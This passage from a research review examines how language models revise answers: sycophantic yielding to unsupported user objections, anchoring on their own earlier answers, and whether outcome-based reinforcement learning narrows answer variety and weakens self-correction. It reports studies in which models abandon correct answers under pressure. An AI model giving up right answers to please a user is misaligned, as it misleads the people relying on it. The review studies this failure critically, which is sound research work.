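The length of the reply also affects how well a model revises. In *Room to Reconsider*, the user objected to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before answering again, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers but changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and spoiled 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The objection was the same both times, so the extra corrections must have come from the model's own work. Even so, it abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at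 least 90% confident.

### Confidence over repeated turns

If seeing an answer once makes a model overconfident, a long conversation might make it more overconfident each time it returns to the subject. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) asked three models a question followed by four neutral requests, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", and compared their stated confidence in the first and fifth turns.

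Only Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence changed significantly, falling by 3.2 percentage points on average. Nearly all of the fall came from open-ended questions, where its confidence dropped from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.1. When the models answered the same question five times in separate chats, Claude's confidence fell by only 0.4 points, so the conversation probably caused most of the fall.

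This evidence is thin because each model answered just 15 questions, only five of them open-ended. On factual questions, the models' confidence began close to 100% and had almost no room to rise. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was least confident about, which encourages doubt. It is also unclear whether Claude's drop in confidence was a mistake, since the open-ended questions had no single right answer to check its confidence against.

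Harshavardhan also reports that conversation disrupted calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. These figures look unreliable because Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first separate chat to 0.005 in the second, although nothing carried over between chats. The scoring must have changed or been very noisy. The experiment is still evidence against a general rule that models grow more confident the longer they talk, but it is weak evidence about any one model.

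### Whether training against yielding increases anchoring

A developer who wants a model to resist pressure might train it on conversations in which its first answer is right, the user objects, and the preferred reply keeps the answer. The model can score equally well by learning to judge objections or by learning to repeat its earlier answer whatever the user writes. If the developer instead trains it on conversations in which the first answer is wrong and the user supplies a correction, the model can score well by adopting whatever answer the latest message supports.

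Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether models keep right answers under pressure and correct wrong ones when given evidence. They used four question sets and four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which they trained with direct preference optimization, a method that uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. Training to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at correcting wrong answers. In the worst case, on a fact-checking set, the share of right answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by 49 to 54 points.

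The reverse also happened on a set of algebra problems, where training the same Llama model to accept evidence raised its correction rate by 15.0 points but also raised its rate of yielding by 11.7 points. Training on both kinds of conversation at once helped, but the two abilities still failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations.

The count of nine overstates how uniform the trade-off was, since it includes a fall of only 1.2 points on one of two measures. The trade-off can also be avoided. On questions about obscure people and things, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure cut yielding by 41.9 points and improved its use of evidence by about 10 points. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) also reports fine-tuning that made models resist pressure while still accepting valid corrections.

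Ma and colleagues suggest that abandoning right answers and repairing wrong ones rely on shared mechanisms inside the model. On one question set, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in each behaviour were the same. In *Room to Reconsider*, adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it abandoning right answers also cut its repair rate from 13.8% to 1.5%, but the model had to answer at once in that test. When it could give full replies, the internal signs that predicted its repairs no longer predicted which right answers it would abandon, so the trade-off may be weaker when models can reason before answering.

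A model's preference for its first answer and its tendency to give that answer up can also increase together. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. The assistants preferred their first answers by a margin roughly 2 to 20 times larger than the base models did, but they gave up right answers more often when a user objected without giving a reason. When the user named a different option, the assistants switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, and several abandoned their most strongly preferred answers almost as readily as their least preferred ones. These models answered with single letters, so the results may not carry over to models that reason first.

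Most of that further training wasn't reinforcement learning on right answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested two models before and after a final stage that did use outcome rewards. The rate at which the models abandoned right answers under pressure rose only slightly, from 63.8% to 67.9% in OLMo 3 and from 45.1% to 45.7% in Tülu 3, so most of the yielding was there before that stage.

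A model can be made to rely more on evidence and less on a user's unsupported claims without retraining. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model picks out the user's unsupported claims and the relevant information in its prompt, and its attention is then shifted from the claims to the information. When the two supported different answers, the method raised the share of cases in which Qwen3.5-9B followed the information from 44.0% to 58.2%, and lowered the share in which it followed the user from 22.5% to 5.5%. However, the information was deliberately false, so these results show that the model used what it was given, not that it judged the information well.

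None of these experiments directly tested whether training a model not to yield makes it anchor more on its own output. Ma and colleagues came closest, but a model can ignore evidence without being attached to its own answer. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to stop favouring options they had chosen, but measured how the models described and scored the options, not whether they changed their answers. A direct test would measure how much a model's confidence rises when it can see its first answer, both before and after training it to resist pressure.

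## Comparing models before and after training on single answers

To find out whether training on single answers weakens revision, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training.

### The ideal test

A researcher would make two copies of one model, train one with reinforcement learning on single questions using an outcome reward, and leave the other unchanged. The researcher would then ask both copies, in neutral words, to review the same inserted answers, some right and some wrong.

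Each copy also revises its own wrong answers to questions that both copies missed, with fresh attempts at those questions as a baseline. Training a third copy for just as long on episodes with several attempts would show whether any loss comes from the single-question episodes or from reinforcement learning in general.

None of the studies below does all of this.

### Repeated answers after "try again"

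The most direct case for harm comes from Liu and colleagues. They took public pairs of models, from before and after reinforcement learning on single questions, and measured how many different answers each model gave over repeated attempts. The share of distinct answers fell in every pair. These are four of them (DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO):

| Training method | Parameters | Before | After |
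|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 32 billion | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| PPO | 7 billion | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1.5 billion | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| GRPO | 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 24.3% |

Most of the starting models had only been trained to predict text, and reinforcement learning was the only training in between, so differences within these pairs are unusually easy to attribute to it. But a model that has never learned to answer questions can also give five different answers because its output is erratic, so some of the variety lost in training may have had no value. The models in each pair also failed on different questions. Even after training, the largest model gave a new answer about two times in three.

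The 15.4% figure is odd because five identical answers would score 20%. Either the models had more than five attempts, or some outputs contained no readable answer.

Liu and colleagues also trained their own model on single questions and looked at the questions it got wrong five times in a row. On nearly 70% of these, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. They report no such figure for the model before training, so the 70% can't show whether training made the model repeat itself more. The way they chose the questions also raises the figure, because a question drops out of the sample if the model varies its answers and gets one right.

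Their main starting model, Qwen2.5 3B, was already prone to repetition. In the entropy test described earlier, Nam and colleagues found that it chose the same option almost every time after they inserted only two copies of a wrong option.

### Success within five attempts

If training made models worse at recovering from a wrong answer, we might expect them to solve fewer problems within five attempts. In the same study, they mostly solved more. Liu and colleagues trained five models on competition mathematics and tested them on nine sets of questions. Success within five attempts rose in 37 of the 45 comparisons, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. These are some of the results for two Qwen2.5 models, in percent:

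| Questions | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (trained on) | 52.3 | 79.7 | 56.4 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 68.0 | 93.0 | 56.3 | 95.2 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 7.8 | 19.5 | 13.3 | 26.3 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 51.6 | 50.1 | 62.5 | 50.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 42.2 | 48.3 | 64.1 | 52.3 |

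These results show revision only if the models could see their earlier attempts when making later ones. Liu and colleagues write that the model trained on single questions made its five attempts independently, and that they scored it by pass@k. But they label the figures a "5-turn success rate" in the table's caption, and they don't specify how the untrained models made their attempts. The "after" figures most likely measure coverage. If the "before" figures come from successive attempts, the two columns don't measure the same thing.

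The results on MMLU suggest that the trained 3B model had little variety left in its answers outside mathematics. MMLU questions have four options, so five independent random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. The model scored 66.8%, which means it often repeated the same wrong answer.

The marking also makes the gains hard to interpret. The smallest Llama model went from 3.9% to 57.8% on MMLU. A single random guess is right 25% of the time, so most of the model's outputs before training can't have contained an answer that the software could read. Liu and colleagues suspect a formatting problem too.

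One of the paper's examples shows the same problem. The model has to find a missing value, X, in a repeating pattern of numbers. The right answer is 1, because the question prints the pattern twice and the second copy has a 1 where the first has X. Before training, the model answered 2, 0, −1, 1 and −1. Its fourth answer was correct, but the software rejected it, perhaps because the model wrote "X = 1" instead of "1". After training on single questions, the model answered 2 five times, with almost the same working each time. The paper presents both runs as failures and describes the first as exploring and the second as stuck. Rejecting correct answers makes untrained models look less accurate than they are and exaggerates what training adds.

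The study also includes copies trained on "try again" episodes, which did better over several turns than the copies trained on single questions. This gap doesn't show whether single-question training weakens revision, because training on several attempts could improve revision even if single-question training does no harm.

### Ordinary PPO with wrong answers in the context

Nam and colleagues came closer to the ideal test, though they only needed a baseline for their own training method. They trained three small models with ordinary PPO on multiple-choice questions, with no errors in the prompts. Then they placed a wrong answer in three earlier assistant turns and asked the question again.

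Across the three models and six question sets, accuracy after the inserted errors was higher with PPO than without it in 12 comparisons and lower in six. The changes ranged from a 2.9-point fall to a 19-point rise, but that rise was for Gemma 2 2B on the question set it had trained on. When a wrong suggestion came from the user instead, the results were again mixed. The largest fall was for Qwen2.5 3B, from 71.6% to 14.4% on a set of school science questions. That figure needs checking, because the same model's trained scores on MMLU-Pro are identical to two decimal places in both conditions, which suggests a copying mistake in the table. Gemma 2 2B's fall on GPQA, from 11.6% to 4.5%, is more believable, though it amounts to only 14 questions.

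Accuracy after an inserted error depends on how well the model resists the error and how well it can answer the question without it, so the next table adds first-answer accuracy. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models retried after their own answers, without feedback. It shows the share of wrong first answers that a model corrected within two more attempts, calculated from the published scores. Each cell gives the percentage before PPO, then the percentage after it.

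| Model and questions | First answer right | Right after three inserted errors | Own errors fixed in two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 28.8 → 29.8 | 17.2 → 19.2 | 11 → 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GPQA | 10.6 → 20.7 | 3.5 → 4.0 | 5 → 8 |
| Qwen3 4B, GPQA | 43.4 → 46.5 | 17.2 → 16.2 | 19 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Social IQA | 69.1 → 69.9 | 55.6 → 55.8 | 19 → 16 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Social IQA | 43.5 → 49.6 | 36.2 → 45.5 | 42 → 34 |
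| Qwen3 4B, Social IQA | 73.6 → 72.4 | 54.8 → 54.4 | 5 → 6 |

On GPQA, PPO nearly doubled Gemma's first-answer accuracy, but almost none of the gain survived three inserted errors. On Social IQA, which asks about everyday social situations, all of Gemma's gain survived and more. (The settings differed somewhat between the tests, so small differences between the columns mean little.)

The models' success at correcting their own errors rose in three cases and fell in three. On GPQA, the changes involve very few answers. Qwen3's success rate, for example, fell from 19% to 12%, or from 21 corrected answers to 13.

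Gemma's decline on Social IQA is based on far more data. The model repaired 528 of 1,256 errors (42%) before training and 382 of 1,122 (34%) after it. But training also reduced the number of errors by 134. If the old model would have repaired all 134 on a retry, its repair rate on the other 1,122 would have been 394 of 1,122, or 35%. The removal of easy errors could therefore explain nearly the whole decline, with no change in the model's ability to revise.

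These experiments therefore show no sign of a large, general loss, but they could easily have missed a modest one. They used small models, short training runs and multiple-choice questions. The developers had also already trained the starting models as assistants, so any harm from that stage would be present in both the before and after results.

### Variety on agentic tasks

There is much more evidence about variety than about repair. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with the versions their developers had trained further. The models had 3 to 35 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each model made up to 128 independent attempts at every task in three agentic benchmarks, which involve calling software tools or shopping on a simulated website.

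Further training raised success on a single attempt, but the base models gained more from extra attempts and often overtook their successors. On the shopping tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 31B solved over 85% within 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the trained version. The results for individual tasks show what happened:

| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
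| Always solved | 0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Training pushed tasks towards both extremes, more strongly in larger models. On the shopping tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 31B overtook the trained version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model had not overtaken its trained version after 128.

To summarise the effect in one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from extra attempts, relative to the share of first attempts that fail:

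$$S(K) = \frac{P_K - \bar{P}}{1 - P_1}$$

Here $P_k$ is pass@k, and $\bar{P}$ is the average of $P_1$ to $P_{K-1}$.

The "sharpening tax" is the base model's $S(K)$ minus the trained model's. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

A model can have a positive tax without having lost anything. Suppose a base model solves each task in 40% of attempts and the trained version solves each in 90%. Both solve nearly every task within 128 attempts, and the trained model is better. But $S(128)$ falls from about 0.020 to 0.009 because the trained model needs fewer retries. Some of the 36 cases may be harmless in this way, though Gemma's results on the shopping tasks clearly aren't.

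Oh and colleagues describe this part of their study as observational. The developers haven't published their full training recipes, which include imitation of written examples as well as reinforcement learning. The base models also had a helpful prompt and software that read their tool calls leniently. This support raised their average success within 32 attempts from 15% to 49% on one benchmark, but the trained models ran without it because it made them worse. The trained models also ran with their reasoning traces switched off.

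A smaller experiment in the same paper does isolate reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and averaged the results over five training runs. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| Training | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 attempt | FrozenLake, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
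| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO, adaptive temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Temperature sets how randomly the model picks tokens. During training, the adaptive version raises the temperature for puzzles the model keeps failing and lowers it for puzzles the model usually solves. This recovered part of the lost coverage and improved success on a single attempt, so at least some of the loss was avoidable.

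The experiment shows that outcome rewards can cause a loss of variety. Each game takes many moves and the model receives the result of every move, so the experiment doesn't show that single-question episodes cause the loss. Evidently, putting several turns into an episode isn't enough to prevent the loss.

The comparison also doesn't directly measure revision between attempts. Each attempt began from scratch, with no record of the last failure, so the model had nothing to revise. The trained model might still solve a task it failed in all 128 fresh attempts if someone told it what had gone wrong. Its higher success on single attempts may also come partly from better repair, since an agent can notice and fix a mistake partway through an attempt.

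### Second looks inside the reasoning trace

The evidence that training for first-answer accuracy doesn't weaken this ability comes mainly from revision before the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to interrupt and restart its own working during training that rewarded only right answers and correct formatting. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such rewards suppress self-checking in general. But a model can recheck its work more often without getting better at fixing its errors.

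Kang and colleagues compared two mathematics models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first candidate answer in the trace rose by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 points in the larger. The additional accuracy gained from the rest of the trace grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly improves the first attempt, not the later reflection.

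That is true of the points gained, but the net share of errors fixed must have risen slightly. After training, the models had fewer wrong first candidates to fix, so fixing the same share would have produced a smaller gain from further work. Instead, the gain grew slightly. Changes of 0.1 and 0.3 points are too small to support a strong conclusion, but their direction suggests that training didn't harm correction.

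Revision inside the trace can also be worth more than its low success rate suggests. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as it reached a candidate answer. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when the model carried on. Carrying on therefore removed 3.8 of 19.1 points of error, or about a fifth. (Part of that may be the detector's fault, if it sometimes stopped the model before it had reached a real answer.)

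### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui attributes poor self-correction to a different stage of training. His benchmark places the same wrong text either at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in the user's message. If the user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, a typical model objects. If its own answer begins by saying so, it may simply stop there. The "blind spot" compares the two success rates:

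$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in own answer})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 60% of the errors in users' messages but only 21% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning traces was 64.5%. These models failed to correct many errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's message.

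Tsui traces this to the written examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. He counted words such as "wait" and "however" in eight public collections of training text. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 and 170 of them, respectively.

He then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all on subjects other than mathematics, and its blind spot on mathematical errors shrank by 76%. This is good evidence that the examples a model imitates can create or reduce the problem. If he is right, a model may be poor at correcting itself before reinforcement learning begins, and outcome rewards would tend to help, because a trace that goes wrong and then recovers is still rewarded.

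Kang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned models on traces from Qwen3-8B and varied how many contained a real correction. Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong candidate with a right one 5.0% of the time when no training traces contained a correction, and 5.3% when all of them did. But even the traces without corrections contained many checks that confirmed answers that were already right. Both results would make sense if imitation teaches a model to recheck its answers but does little to improve its ability to find errors.

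Other results from Tsui fit that explanation. He added the single word "Wait" after the wrong text, with no training at all, and the average blind spot fell by 89%. The next table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own text:

| Model without reasoning trace | Alone | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% (DeepSeek-R1) |
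| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% (same model, reasoning on) |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 86% | 88% (same model, reasoning on) |

The Qwen3 rows are the most informative because the parameters are identical in both modes. After reinforcement learning, the same model corrects 5% of these errors when it answers directly and 89% when it reasons first. Results on the long addition task were similar. An evaluator who tested only the direct mode could easily blame the training for a weakness that mostly disappears with reasoning.

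None of these rows isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek and Phi-4 pairs also differ in the written examples used to train them. The benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one. The wrong text also often ends with a finished answer, after which a model would naturally end its turn. Part of the blind spot may therefore be a tendency to end the turn there, which wouldn't prevent a model from revising when a user asks it to.

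### How close each comparison comes

| Comparison | Same model before and after | Only single-question reinforcement learning in between | Model sees an earlier wrong answer | Same errors for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, distinct answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, success in five attempts | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Nam and colleagues, inserted errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
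| Nam and colleagues, own errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oh and colleagues, public models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oh and colleagues, games | Yes | No, many moves per episode | No | No |
| Kang and colleagues, before and after | Yes | Yes | Only inside the trace | No |
| Tsui, reasoning counterparts | No | No | Yes, in an unfinished answer | Yes |

The test with inserted errors comes closest to the ideal, and its results are mixed. PPO lowered accuracy by more than three points in only two cases, both after a wrong suggestion from the user: Gemma's fall on GPQA and the doubtful 14.4% figure. The clearest evidence of harm is the drop in variety in both the public pairs and the controlled game experiment.

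A better test wouldn't need any new training, because the pairs of models that Liu and colleagues used are public. A researcher could give both models in each pair the same few hundred wrong solutions, mixed with right ones, and use the same neutral prompt to ask for a review. The scoring would need to allow for differences in how the starting models format their answers, since a base model that revises its answer but states it in an unexpected form can be mistaken for one that failed to revise.

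## Why rewarding only the first answer could weaken revision

In single-turn training, each episode ends when the model finishes its answer, so any change in how the model revises a finished answer is a side effect.

Such a side effect could arise in three main ways. Training could narrow the model's answers until a second attempt is nearly always the same as the first. The model could copy its old answer because that answer is in the context. Or it could lack practice at correcting mistakes in its own finished answers. Narrowing would make the model worse at revision than it was before training, while copying and lack of practice could leave it as bad as before.

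### How narrowing leads to repetition

Suppose a model ignores its earlier attempts, so each answer to a question is an independent draw from the same distribution $q$. The chance that two draws agree is

$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2$$

The entropy $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y)\ln q(y)$ measures how spread out the answers are. (It uses natural logarithms here, unlike the entropy figures for inserted answers, which used base 2.) Liu and colleagues derive a link between the two. The sum above is the average value of $q(y)$ when $y$ itself comes from $q$. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

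$$\ln \text{Coll}(q) = \ln \mathbb{E}[q(y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\ln q(y)] = -H(q)$$

and therefore $\text{Coll}(q) \ge e^{-H(q)}$. The lower the entropy, the higher the minimum rate of repetition.

If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, its entropy is about 0.39 and the bound is 0.67. The actual chance of a repeat is 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.815. With four equally likely answers, the entropy is 1.39, and both the bound and the actual chance are 0.25. (Liu and colleagues also give what they call a tighter bound, but it reduces to one divided by the number of possible answers. That is 0.33 in the first example, which is looser.)

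Repetition does harm only when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the answer with probability 0.9 is right, a model that starts with one of the others has a 90% chance of recovering on its next attempt. If the right answer is one of those with probability 0.05, the chance is 5% on the next attempt and only 19% over the next four. Training that concentrates probability on right answers therefore makes recovery from an unlucky wrong answer more likely. Revision depends on how narrow the model's range of answers is on the questions it tends to get wrong, and an average over all questions can hide that.

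The bound also assumes that earlier turns don't affect the model's answers. Liu and colleagues make this assumption because single-turn training doesn't guarantee any ability to use earlier turns. But a model's distribution after a wrong answer and "try again" can differ from its distribution for the bare question, so even a very narrow model can revise well if it uses the feedback. Suppose the model in the first example is told that its most likely answer is wrong, rules it out and keeps the other two in proportion. The probability of the right answer then rises from 5% to 50% in one step.

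Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy that reads its history solves at least as many problems in $k$ attempts as the best policy that doesn't. This follows because a policy that can read its history can also ignore it. But the proof compares the best possible policies, and training may produce neither. They also argue that each later attempt is at least as likely to succeed as the first. That assumes the model avoids answers it knows to be wrong, which is the ability in dispute.

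Their most striking observation is that a trained model gave the same wrong answer five times on nearly 70% of the questions it kept failing. This is compatible with narrowing. A model whose answers didn't depend on its earlier ones would produce this figure if its most likely wrong answer had a probability of about 93% on each question, since 0.93⁵ is about 0.70. But a model with more varied first answers could produce the same figure by copying its first answer on later attempts.

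### Which part of the reward narrows the answers

To separate the effects of rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones, Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on their right answers or only on their wrong ones. They compared them with the untrained model and with copies that learned from both. These are the percentages of problems solved on two sets of competition mathematics:

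| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 attempts | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO (both) | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

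On MATH, penalising wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points without reducing the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Rewarding right answers raised single-attempt accuracy slightly less and lowered the share solved within 256 attempts by 5.7 points. The AIME figures for 256 attempts are less informative, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and the trained models' scores differ from the untrained model's by at most two problems.

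The explanation lies in how each update changes the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. When the model picks token $y$ with probability $\pi_y$ and the final answer is right, the scores change in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y \propto \pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -\pi_v\,\pi_y \quad (v \ne y)$$

Suppose the model can continue with token A (probability 0.6), B (0.3) or C (0.1). If it picks A and the final answer is right, A's score changes by +0.24, B's by −0.18 and C's by −0.06. B's score falls even if B would also have led to a right answer. Repeated many times, these changes leave A with almost all the probability. If the model picks A and the final answer is wrong, the signs are reversed, so A's score falls by 0.24 while B's rises by 0.18 and C's by 0.06, in proportion to the probabilities B and C already had.

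Penalties don't always widen the distribution, though. If the model picks C and is wrong, C loses 0.09, A gains 0.06 and B gains 0.03. Penalising a rare mistake therefore raises the most likely answer the most.

Ordinary training combines both effects, and the balance between them can be changed. When Zhu and colleagues cut the weight on right answers to a tenth, the model matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with a single attempt and solved 96.7% of the problems within 256 attempts. Ordinary training also doesn't always reduce variety compared with training on wrong answers only. Qwen3-4B solved 93.9% of problems on one attempt and 98.2% within 64 after ordinary training with GRPO, and 94.0% and 98.0% after training on wrong answers only. That model could already solve most of these problems in its separate reasoning mode, so it may have had less to learn.

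### How narrowing spreads to unsolved questions

GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the sampled answers are wrong. So it isn't obvious why training should make a model's answers less varied on questions it can't solve, which are the ones where revision matters most.

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tracked every answer the models gave during training. They compared these with the same number of answers from each untrained model. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but the untrained models eventually solved more of the training problems. On problems that remained unsolved, the models in training had also tried fewer different answers.

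If training on each question affected only the answers to that question, a model in training should answer an unsolved question just as the untrained model would. The researchers conclude that the narrowing spreads from solved questions to unsolved ones. A selection effect could skew the count of different answers, because the two models leave different questions unsolved. The count of solved questions avoids this problem because it covers the whole training set, and it supports the same conclusion.

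### Entropy loss during training

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. Without measures to prevent it, entropy fell steeply at the start and then drifted towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Accuracy $R$ followed the curve

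$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

They also derive the size of the change in entropy from one update, for a simplified policy with a separate score for every output in every context:

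$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a \mid s),\; \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the context, $a$ an output, $A$ its advantage and $\eta$ the learning rate. Entropy falls when the outputs the model already favours also earn more reward. This usually happens in a model that is right more often than chance, and in their measurements the covariance stayed positive throughout training. Rewarding an unlikely right answer raises entropy. This qualifies Zhu and colleagues' result, because reward narrows a model when the rewarded answers were already likely.

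Later experiments count against the curve's suggestion that a model has to give up entropy to become more accurate. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an extra term that pushed entropy back up whenever it fell below its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had levelled off early. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy also varied by task, from −0.89 on programming to +0.63 on following instructions. Cui and colleagues had warned that their curve might not be universal.

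GRPO, like PPO, clips probability ratios, and the upper clipping limit can determine whether entropy collapses. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit from 20% to 28%, entropy rose during training instead of falling. The usual limit mostly restricts how much training can raise the probability of unlikely tokens that led to good answers. Two developers who both train on single answers could therefore end up with models whose answers differ greatly in variety.

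Jin and colleagues also found that, before training, the model gave its right responses clearly higher probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both and shrank the gap. This could affect revision more directly, because a model that relied on its own uncertainty to decide which answers to reconsider would have a weaker signal, but the researchers didn't test revision.

These entropy figures can't be used directly in the repetition bound because they are averages per token, and the bound depends on the entropy of final answers. Suppose a 500-token solution has one uncertain token, where two equally likely options lead to different answers. The average entropy per token is 0.69 / 500, or about 0.001, which would suggest that the model almost always repeats itself. But the entropy of the final answer is 0.69, and two attempts agree only half the time. Token entropy can also be high when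 the final answer never changes, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. Jin and colleagues found that models with lower token entropy gave less varied responses, but an evaluator who wants to predict repetition still has to count final answers.

Narrowing might also affect revision inside the reasoning trace. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that self-checks and error corrections tend to appear where token entropy is high. Training that removes this uncertainty might also remove the points at which a model reconsiders. However, the reported link is only a correlation, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces contained more rechecking of earlier steps as its training with outcome rewards continued.

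### Copying what is in the context

Sinha and colleagues suggested that models make errors in long tasks because they learn to continue a text in the most likely way. The same explanation applies to repeated answers. If the assistant has already answered "18 dollars" twice in a conversation, the most likely continuation is a third "18 dollars".

This explanation doesn't depend on outcome rewards, and models had the weakness before these rewards were widely used to train them to reason. Huang and colleagues found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, the year before OpenAI released o1, which did much to popularise that training.

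Models also copy their earlier replies when a question has no right answer. Nam and colleagues took 95 questions that people had asked chatbots and had three models answer each one 50 times. Then they placed five copies of one of the model's own replies in the conversation and asked again. The average number of different replies fell from 49.4 to 7.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 42.4 to 17.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When asked whether people would buy a pill that promised a flat stomach in three days, Gemini gave the same reply word for word 44 times out of 50.

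GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48.5 to 45.6. All three models began as text predictors, so this shared origin alone can't determine how strongly a model copies. Later training or the way developers run the models must also matter.

Copying from the context can explain why a model revises badly, but it explains a decline in revision only if training on single answers makes the model more likely to copy. The tests with inserted errors, run before and after training, gave mixed results on whether it does. In principle, outcome rewards could even reduce copying, because a model that repeats a wrong candidate answer in its reasoning trace loses the reward.

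### Lack of practice

Repeating a rejected answer never earns a reward, but single-turn training gives a model no chance to learn this.

A model gets some practice at checking its answers inside its reasoning trace, but probably more at confirming them than at changing them. Most of the rechecks that Kang and colleagues counted confirmed the earlier answer, and the models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones. If the same is true during training, the model mainly practises confirming answers that were already right.

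Lack of practice most naturally explains why revision fails to improve. It could explain a decline only if the training updates also weakened the model's existing ability to revise.

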